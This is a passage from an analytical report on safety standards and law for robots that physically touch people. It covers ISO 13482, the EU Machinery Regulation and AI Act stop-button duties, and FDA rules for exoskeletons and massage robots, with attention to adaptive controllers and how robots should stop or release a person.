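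A numerical limit works better. Suppose an exoskeleton's peak torque starts at 10 newton-metres and adapts to 18 over a month. If the manufacturer has specified a maximum of 12, the rule requires a new assessment soon after the adaptation begins, but if the maximum is 20, it never requires one. Both manufacturers could follow the guidance, yet the one with the looser limit would have fewer reassessments to do, which is a bad incentive. The looser limit should have made the original assessment harder, though, because it had to cover every torque up to 20.

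It is also unclear who is responsible when the controller has altered itself. The guidance points towards the manufacturer, who is responsible for the robot's autonomous actions. This is reasonable for an exoskeleton that adapts in someone's home, since the wearer cannot assess a change they may not have noticed. But the manufacturer can assess the change only if the robot records and reports it. The draft's cybersecurity clause covers access rights and stable operation, which should help keep out unauthorised changes, but access controls would not stop online adaptation because it is authorised.

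The gap is much smaller for a frozen policy, because a person can decide before each new release whether the old assessment still applies.

### Forces that come from a learned controller

ISO 13482 covers forces set by a learned controller. A cuff that presses too hard is a hazard whether a neural network or a hand-written formula set the torque, and neither the title nor the guidance of the clause on force control distinguishes between the two.

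The draft's chapter on wearable robots covers these hazards quite well. A wrong estimate of the wearer's effort could produce excessive assistance. A policy trained on flexible people could push a stiff knee past its range. A torque that arrives half a second late would count as uncoordinated motion. The draft has headings for design measures, safeguards, information for users, and verification under each hazard.

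The draft is less specific about robot arms. Its clause on joint injuries is in the chapter on wearable robots, but a dressing robot can twist a stiff shoulder without being strapped to it. A general clause on physical contact during interaction may cover this case. If it does not, the manufacturer has to identify the hazard independently and choose a limit for it.

Lifting people is a bigger omission, because it is the task in which a badly chosen stop can do the most harm. The 2024 draft removes the clauses on person carriers and provides no requirements for transporting people, which might exclude a robot that moves someone from a bed to a chair. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of a common standard for service and industrial robots, excludes transporting and lifting people. It also excludes robots that ISO 13482 covers, so it is not designed to fill the gap.

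### Refusals and frail users

No clause title in either edition mentions consent or refusal. The standard covers stop functions and manual controls, which help someone who can reach a button. The draft also has a clause on the danger of people being unaware of a robot, but no equivalent clause on a robot failing to detect what a person wants.

This gap exists partly because ISO limits the draft's scope primarily to human safety, so manufacturers look for things that could cause harm. A robot that holds someone's wrist with 6 N after they have tried to pull away may cause no injury. A risk assessment could therefore score the event as harmless, even though the person has clearly refused.

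A manufacturer could bring refusal into the assessment under the draft's clause on mental stress, since being held against one's will is stressful. The guidance's aim of avoiding discomfort also gives the manufacturer grounds to treat a push as a warning. But neither the clause nor the aim would require the robot to detect a refusal from someone who cannot speak or press a button, and cautious and careless designers could interpret them very differently.

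The gap in limits for frail users is easier to establish, because ISO acknowledged it. The 2014 edition covers users of any age or capability, but ISO wrote in its introduction that future editions might include "more complete numeric data" for groups such as children, older people and pregnant women. The introduction to the 2024 draft no longer contains that sentence. Instead, in a footnote to some of the standards the draft cites, ISO tells manufacturers to consider whether figures such as body dimensions and how fast people approach a machine are relevant to the robot's users, especially older people and children.

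That is good advice, but a manufacturer needs data to follow it. An engineer who decides that a force limit measured on healthy adults is too high for an 85-year-old still has to choose a lower one, and without measurements can only guess whether it should be half the original limit or a tenth.

### One robot with medical and non-medical uses

ISO 13482 does not apply to medical devices (ISO, 2014). Under the guidance, whether a robot counts as medical depends on its intended use. The same wearable robot is a medical device if it compensates for a disability, but a physical assistant robot if a care worker wears it to help move a patient.

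Many of the robots in this field are close to the boundary between medical and non-medical robots. Under the guidance's definition, a feeding robot would be medical if its user cannot lift a spoon, because it compensates for a disability, but a robot that helps a tired, healthy person into a coat would not be. The guidance's examples of medical robots include one that transfers a patient between a bed and a wheelchair, whereas Accenture lists help with getting out of bed under ISO 13482. ISO admits that the scopes of its standards overlap, and leaves the manufacturer to choose the robot's type, intended use and limits.

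The guidance recommends considering both sets of standards for a robot with several purposes, and gives the example of one that serves food and dispenses medicine. The 2024 draft similarly applies to any robot with at least one intended use within its scope. This works when the manufacturer has planned each use.

Adaptation can move a robot into medical use without anyone planning it. Suppose a company sells an exoskeleton to reduce fatigue on long walks, and a customer keeps wearing it after a stroke. The controller detects a weaker left leg and gradually gives it more help. The robot is now compensating for a disability, although its label, its maker's intention and its risk assessment have not changed. A stop condition that cuts the torque was safe for a tired walker but may make this wearer fall.

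A strict limit on the difference in assistance between the two legs would be a practical safeguard. If the controller reached this limit, the exoskeleton could stop adapting and advise the wearer to see a clinician. The public guidance does not require such a limit, but adding one would be consistent with specifying limits of use.

### ISO's answer on machine learning in machinery

ISO/TR 22100-5, a short report on machine learning and machine safety (ISO, 2021), concludes that ordinary risk assessment can "completely" address the risks of AI in machinery, provided that the AI acts within limits set by the manufacturer. But the report excludes machine learning designed to act beyond specified limits in ways that can be unpredictable. It also excludes AI in safety systems, including safety-related sensors.

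These exclusions remove the hardest cases from the report, including controllers that may adapt without a fixed limit and neural networks that detect refusals and trigger a stop. The conclusion is sound for the remaining cases, but it is nearly true by definition, since the report covers only AI whose limits the manufacturer has already set.

The report's main example is a driverless vehicle that uses AI to choose its route and speed through a factory. Without AI, the vehicle follows fixed routes, mostly separated from people. When AI varies the route and speed within set boundaries, people may be anywhere inside them, and brake wear is harder to predict. The designers add sensors that slow or stop the vehicle when they detect people, and keep its speed low enough that contact does no harm.

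A vehicle's boundary is an area of floor and a maximum speed, but a robot that touches people needs boundaries for force, duration, joint angle and the parts of the body it may touch, some of which differ from person to person. Slowing down or stopping when a sensor detects someone doesn't help either, because a person is already there when the robot's task begins.

Another example shows how much factory safety depends on keeping people away. An automatic laser cutter removes cut parts from a metal sheet. If a part sticks, the machine tries again as often as necessary and shares what it learns with other machines of the same type. ISO concludes that this learning needs no extra safety measures, because guards keep people away from the cutting table. A dressing robot that learned this way would pull on someone's arm at every attempt, and a mistake it shared could affect every other customer.

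### Does a risk-based standard already cover everything?

Critics of ISO 13482 have concentrated on gaps other than adaptive behaviour. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, argue that the standard treats public places as though they had the same hazards as homes and offices. It lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders from robots in crowds, and does not allow for social norms about distance or for people who misbehave around robots. Salvini and colleagues want ISO to amend the standard or create a new one.

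Much of the argument concerns robots that should avoid touching anyone, and it is not about learning. It applies in part to care homes, because visitors and other residents can get in the way. A resident might tug at a robot's arm while it is washing someone else, and the robot would need to detect that the tug did not come from the person it was touching.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, makes a criticism more directly about adaptation. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an interview about the new edition, Lee argues that safety is not a fixed property of the machine, because the robot changes what the person does and the person changes what the robot perceives and does next.

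Suppose a movement needs 60 newton-metres of torque at the hip, of which an exoskeleton supplies 12 and the wearer 48. If the exoskeleton stops, the wearer has to produce 25% more torque. Over several months, the wearer comes to rely on the assistance, and the controller raises the exoskeleton's share to 30 newton-metres. A stop now requires the wearer to double their torque at once. The exoskeleton's torque may have stayed within its limit throughout, but stopping has become more dangerous because both the wearer and the controller have changed.

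Lee also rejects the remedy of restricting where and with whom the robot may work. A home robot has to cope with older residents, children, visitors, pets and clutter, so one that is safe only with healthy adults in tidy rooms would be of little use. This is a fair objection to the guidance's method of narrowing the limits until a hazard disappears, but it is less persuasive for a robot with one task. A feeding robot can reasonably be limited to one seated user at a table, and someone can check that these conditions are met before each meal.

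Lee claims that the standard lacks binding criteria and test methods for hazards that arise from the interaction between the person and the robot. The companion collection of tests supports this, since its only procedure for autonomous decisions covers object identification. IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the interview goes too far in describing the revision as proposing no test methods. The 2024 draft has a verification heading under most hazards, including autonomous decisions, and an annex with an example of how to evaluate braking distance. The complaint about missing enforcement is weaker, because enforcing rules is a job for governments.

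There is also little research on the subject. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer concerned standards. It also found that standards lag behind the technology, but it covers humanoids in general and does not show which clause of ISO 13482 is out of date.

Defenders of the standard can reasonably reply to these critics that a risk-based standard does not need a clause for every technology. Its hazard list is open-ended, "incorrect autonomous decisions" includes the decisions of a neural network, and the manufacturer remains responsible for anything the list leaves out. Fixed numerical limits could also make care worse. A single force limit low enough for pulling a sleeve onto someone's arm would stop a robot from turning them in bed, and one high enough for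 turning them would let the robot injure their shoulder while pulling the sleeve.

This reply answers the question of who has to deal with the hazard, but it is weaker on what the manufacturer has to show. Two companies could sell the same adaptive massage robot, one with a fixed refusal threshold and the other with a threshold that rises each time a carer overrides it. Both could write a risk assessment and judge the remaining risk acceptable, and the public guidance gives an assessor little basis for rejecting the second. The assumption about responsibility also dates from when robots made simple decisions, and ISO expected to revisit it.

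The missing requirements could be procedures instead of numbers. The clause on autonomous decisions could require manufacturers to list every setting that may change during use, fix its limits outside the learning software, and name the event that triggers a new risk assessment. For robots that touch people, it could also require them to test the robot with each way its intended users can refuse. These requirements would apply to both a sleeve and a lift, and each manufacturer could still choose the force that suits the task.

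## Which laws and other standards apply?

The law that governs a robot depends mainly on what its maker sells it for. In the European Union, the same arm, pressing on someone's back with 50 N, counts as a machine if the maker sells it for relaxation but as a medical device if the maker sells it to treat back pain. Both versions need a way to stop. The EU's AI Act also requires a stop button or a similar procedure for some AI systems, but this requirement can apply directly only to the medical version.

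The table shows how the main rules apply to three robots. A *notified body* is an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products before sale.

| | Spa massage robot | Exoskeleton for a person with paralysis | Home humanoid that helps someone stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main EU law | Machinery Regulation | Medical Device Regulation | Either, depending on how the maker sells it |
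| AI Act's stop-button duty | Does not apply directly | Applies from 2 August 2028 if a notified body has to assess the device | Applies directly only if the robot is a medical device |
| US rules | Wellness product or low-risk massager | Class II medical device | Consumer product or medical device |
| Closest safety standard | ISO 13482 | IEC 80601-2-78 | ISO 13482 if it is not a medical device |

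The humanoid is the hardest to classify. EU device law covers products that compensate for a disability, and a product's intended purpose depends partly on the maker's advertising. A robot sold for housework could therefore come under device law if its advertising shows it lifting a disabled person out of a chair.

### What EU machinery law requires of a stop

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so it does not cover most of the learned controllers described earlier. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use that the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws already cover, but this exclusion does not apply to a massage robot in a spa. It is debatable whether a home humanoid counts as a household appliance.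 If it does, the stopping rules below do not apply to it.

The regulation has separate rules for different stops:

- After a *normal stop*, the machine has to cut the power to the motors concerned.
- An *operational stop* leaves the power on when the work requires it, but the machine has to monitor and maintain the stopped condition.
- An *emergency stop* has to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it also has to trigger protective movements or allow them.

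The rule on emergency stops is a better fit than the factory stop categories for robots that touch people. It gives the maker of a massage robot a legal basis for designing the robot to lift the tool off the client's back before it cuts the power. A manufacturer may also leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk.

The rule on operational stops is weaker, because an arm that halts and keeps pressing on a thigh complies with it. The general duty to reduce risks would still require the manufacturer to deal with the pressure, but none of the three rules requires the robot to let go.

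For the humanoid, the most demanding rules concern power failure and stability. A power failure must not create a hazardous situation or cause the machine to drop anything it is holding. The rule's term for a held object, "piece", suggests a workpiece, but dropping a half-standing person is plainly a hazardous situation. The robot must also be stable enough not to fall over during use, which is difficult for a machine that needs power to balance.

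A manufacturer may fall short of these requirements if the state of the art makes them impossible to meet, but it must come as close as it can. A claim of impossibility would be weak for a robot that helps people stand, because a wide wheeled base already solves much of the problem.

Some of these machinery rules may also apply to a medical exoskeleton. In the European Union, more specific laws take priority for the risks they cover, and medical device law applies machinery requirements that are more specific than its own. The exoskeleton's maker should therefore also check the machinery rules on stopping.

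### Does a frozen policy count as "self-evolving"?

The Machinery Regulation adds duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. If software performs its safety functions, the machine must record data on the safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep them for a year.

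Where relevant, these machines must also respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example by speaking or gesturing, and tell operators what they are about to do. The rule does not list the human signals a machine has to notice, but it is the closest EU machinery law comes to covering withdrawal of consent. It could support a requirement that a massage robot react when a client pushes it away. However, a machine could respond without stopping. The rule is also part of a clause on reducing the operator's discomfort and stress, and a person being washed by a robot may not be its operator.

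The limit on movement space is also poorly suited to contact, because a controller can learn to press twice as hard while staying in exactly the same space. A separate rule covers that case better by forbidding changes to a machine's settings, including changes the machine makes while learning, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. This rule applies to all control systems, so it does not depend on the meaning of "self-evolving".

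The regulation does not define the term. Intertek applies it to models that stopped learning before sale. The company sells testing services, so it has a commercial interest in a broad definition, but the regulation's text gives that definition some support. The European Union's stated reasons for stricter assessment include "data dependency" and "opacity", and a frozen neural network has both. The preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network arguably meets the first condition but not the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour by hand.

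There are also good arguments for defining "self-evolving" narrowly. The rules on outside assessment refer to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". If all machine learning counted as self-evolving, the word "self-evolving" would be redundant. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve during its life, which suggests that the term refers to change after sale.

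However, a narrow definition would cover almost nothing, because few manufacturers would let a safety function keep learning in use when the regulation forbids any change that could make it hazardous. The broad definition better fits the purpose of the rule, although the narrow one is closer to the ordinary meaning of "evolving".

Official guidance has not settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission released the first four chapters of its guide in the autumn of 2026, but the editorial group had not fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. The guide will not be legally binding. Until the guidance on AI safety functions appears, a manufacturer that uses a frozen network in a safety function would be wise to plan for an outside assessment.

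### Can a conventional stop avoid outside assessment?

Manufacturers can usually assess their own machinery. The European Parliament lists six categories that always need an outside assessment, and two of them involve machine learning. These two cover safety components sold separately and machines with built-in machine learning systems, but only where machine learning ensures a safety function.

A learned policy that moves a massage tool along someone's back does the robot's ordinary work and does not perform a safety function. If conventional electronics limit the force and stop the arm, the policy does not put the robot in either category, even if it keeps learning. The manufacturer can then normally do its own assessment of the robot.

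This encourages manufacturers to keep the stop separate from the policy, which is good engineering. But the separation has to be real. It fails in at least three cases:

- The robot needs the learned policy to stop safely. A humanoid that relies on a learned balancing policy to reach a standstill is using machine learning in its emergency stop, even if the button is conventional.
- A neural network triggers the stop, for example when it detects that someone is in pain.
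- The manufacturer relies on the policy's gentle training to keep the force acceptable, so the training becomes the protective measure.

The second case creates a bad incentive. A massage robot that uses a neural network to detect refusals might need an outside assessment, which the manufacturer could avoid by leaving the detector out or calling it a comfort feature. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every robot that touches people to respond to refusal, whatever technology it uses.

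### Which robots need the AI Act's stop button?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers of these systems to make human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

That wording is useful for an exoskeleton, because a wearer balanced on one leg is not in a safe state. However, the overseer may be a therapist rather than the wearer, so a manufacturer could give the therapist a button and still leave a wearer with weak hands unable to stop the exoskeleton.

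Under European Union rules, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. A law called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed these rules in July 2026. AI used only for convenience or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety.

A learned controller in an exoskeleton for a person with paralysed legs clearly meets the first test, because an error could make the wearer fall. Whether it meets the second depends on the device's class. EU law requires a notified body to assess most medical devices above the lowest class, and an exoskeleton that delivers therapy would normally be in a higher class. A company might argue that an exoskeleton used only for getting around belongs in the lowest class, as electric wheelchairs do. If the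 argument succeeded, the stop-button duty would not apply, although the wearer's risk of falling would be the same.

The massage robot's learned controller could injure someone by pressing too hard, so it may also be a safety component under the AI Act. But if conventional electronics provide the safety functions, machinery law requires no outside assessment, so the robot fails the second test. In that case, Article 14 would not have applied to it even before the Omnibus.

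The Omnibus matters more for a massage robot that uses machine learning in a safety function. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A of its list of product laws, but apply to products under Section B only through the product's own law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the German safety standards commission KAN, describes the change as a late amendment that "long remained contentious".

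The stop-button duty can therefore apply directly to the medical exoskeleton, but not to the massage robot. This makes little practical difference to the stop button, because machinery law already requires the massage robot to have an emergency stop. It matters more for the other duties on high-risk systems, such as those on training data and reporting serious incidents.

#### Medical devices may move too

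According to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, the high-risk duties will apply to most medical devices with AI from 2 August 2028. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one exoskeleton of a given model before that date can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Retraining the policy might well count as such a change if it alters how the exoskeleton moves, but a manufacturer could argue that the design is the same.

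Medical devices might also leave Section A, the group with direct duties, before the date arrives. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that EU negotiators decided in May 2026 to keep them there. But according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, a separate reform of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would move them to Section B and end the direct high-risk duties, though the Commission could add similar requirements later.

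The proposal is still under consideration. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's TÜV association, whose members test and certify products, warned against removing medical devices from the AI Act. Its members would probably lose work if the duties were removed, but the concern is reasonable. If the reform passes unchanged, Article 14 will not apply directly to the exoskeleton or the massage robot.

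### What must the Commission add to machinery law?

The Omnibus requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on:

- risk management and the quality of training data
- technical documentation, record-keeping and information for users
- human oversight, including the stop procedure
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
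- quality management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents

The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation itself. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, concludes that the requirements' effectiveness will depend on what the Commission writes and how well it adapts the rules to machines.

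A rule for robots that touch people would need to add two requirements to those in Article 14. The manufacturer would have to specify the safe state for each task, including how the robot releases the person. The robot would also need a stop control that the person being touched can use. Neither requirement would need a fixed force limit, so the same rule could cover both massaging and lifting a person.

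The Omnibus limits the new rules to AI that is high-risk under the AI Act's two tests, so even well-written requirements would leave out many robots. For example, they would not cover a massage robot with a learned controller and a conventional stop, though the general machinery rules would still apply to it.

#### Updates that the manufacturer planned

Machinery law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and whoever makes the modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary.

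Suppose a massage robot's maker plans monthly updates that adjust the strokes. The original risk assessment has to cover those updates, but none of them counts as a substantial modification. This rule is sensible if the maker has set firm limits on what an update can change. If the plan is only that the robot will "improve with use", the maker has assessed very little. No outside body checks the plan for a self-assessed robot before sale.

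New EU rules on manufacturers' liability cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. People can also claim for medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter if a robot held someone who was trying to get away.

### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also classifies products by intended use. It defines a powered lower-limb exoskeleton as a prescription device worn over paralysed or weakened limbs for medical purposes, and puts it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The manufacturer normally has to show that a new model is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and to meet *special controls* written for this type of device.

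Several of these controls concern stopping. The manufacturer must test the exoskeleton's commands and safeguards under worst-case conditions, and again after durability testing. It must also verify any manual override and show that the safeguards are accurate. Clinical tests must account for the terrain and the supervision the wearer needs. A training programme must teach the wearer, the clinician and any companion to use all the safety features.

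These controls are more specific to exoskeletons than anything in the AI Act, and they cover devices worn down by use as well as new ones. But the manufacturer has to verify a manual override only "if present", and the controls do not specify the wearer's posture after a stop. They apply equally to learned and hand-written controllers.

#### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that plans to change an AI device after sale can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application each time. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

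An exoskeleton maker could use such a plan to retrain a controller on data from new wearers. The plan might keep the maximum torque at its original value, set a limit for errors in the network's estimates, and require the maker to repeat the stop tests before each release. It could also cover automatic changes that differ between wearers, such as those made by online adaptation. The changes should keep the device within its intended use, so if the device is intended for people who can walk unaided, the plan would not let the maker extend it to people with paralysed legs.

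This procedure handles adaptation better than the EU's machinery rules, because a regulator reviews the limits before the changes begin. How well it works still depends on the plan, because the FDA's guidance covers AI devices in general and the manufacturer has to propose stop tests that suit an exoskeleton.

#### A massage robot sold as wellness

A massage robot can avoid most of this review if it qualifies as a low-risk wellness product. Under its general wellness policy, the FDA does not enforce device rules for low-risk products promoted only for a healthy lifestyle, such as helping people relax. The policy does not cover products that would be too risky without regulatory controls. A robot that presses on someone's back with two motorised arms is harder to classify as low-risk than a sleep-tracking app.

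If the company claims that the robot relieves minor muscle aches, the robot may be a *therapeutic massager*. These are class I devices, and most do not need FDA review before sale. The exemption does not cover devices that use a fundamentally different technology, and a regulator could reasonably decide that a robot guided by cameras and learned software is one of them. Without such a decision, a company could sell the robot under either description before the FDA had examined its stop function.

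Other laws apply mainly after something goes wrong. In the National Law Review's *If You Are Uptight About AI, This May Relax You* (2025), lawyers who examined Aescape's robot raised possible claims for malpractice or a defective product, advised gyms and spas to make sure they have an effective indemnity, and asked whether a robot might need a licence, as human massage therapists do. If the robot is a consumer product, the company must promptly report serious safety defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. None of these rules specifies how quickly the arms must move away when a client presses stop.

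Whether the humanoid counts as a medical device could depend on what its maker sells it for. If the maker sells it to help disabled people stand, the FDA could treat it as one, as it does powered patient lifts. If the maker sells it as a household helper that can also offer an arm to lean on, it may reach homes without any government review of how it stops.

### Medical and humanoid standards

The main international standard for medical exoskeletons is IEC 80601-2-78, published in 2019. It covers robots that physically interact with patients to assess, rehabilitate, compensate for or relieve impaired movement. Manufacturers use it together with IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment.

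Unlike the factory stop categories, the general standard requires equipment to have a means of releasing the patient quickly and safely after a breakdown, a power failure, a protective stop or an emergency stop. Using the emergency stop must not create a further hazard or prevent the movements needed to remove the original one. Halting an exoskeleton's motors is therefore not enough if the wearer is still strapped in and about to fall.

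The same requirement would be useful for a massage robot or a home humanoid. The maker can adopt it voluntarily, but has no duty to if the robot is not a medical device. The requirement covers only release after a fault or a stop, so it does not help a patient whose attempt to refuse goes undetected.

ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It was a working draft in 2025. The standard should help with the problem of stopping a robot that falls without power, but it covers only industrial robots, so it would not apply to a humanoid that helps someone stand at home.

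A manufacturer can still sell the humanoid in the EU without a suitable harmonised standard if it documents that its technical solutions meet the legal requirements. The manufacturer would have to show what happens if the power fails or someone presses stop while the person is halfway out of the chair, and no published standard yet provides a test for that.
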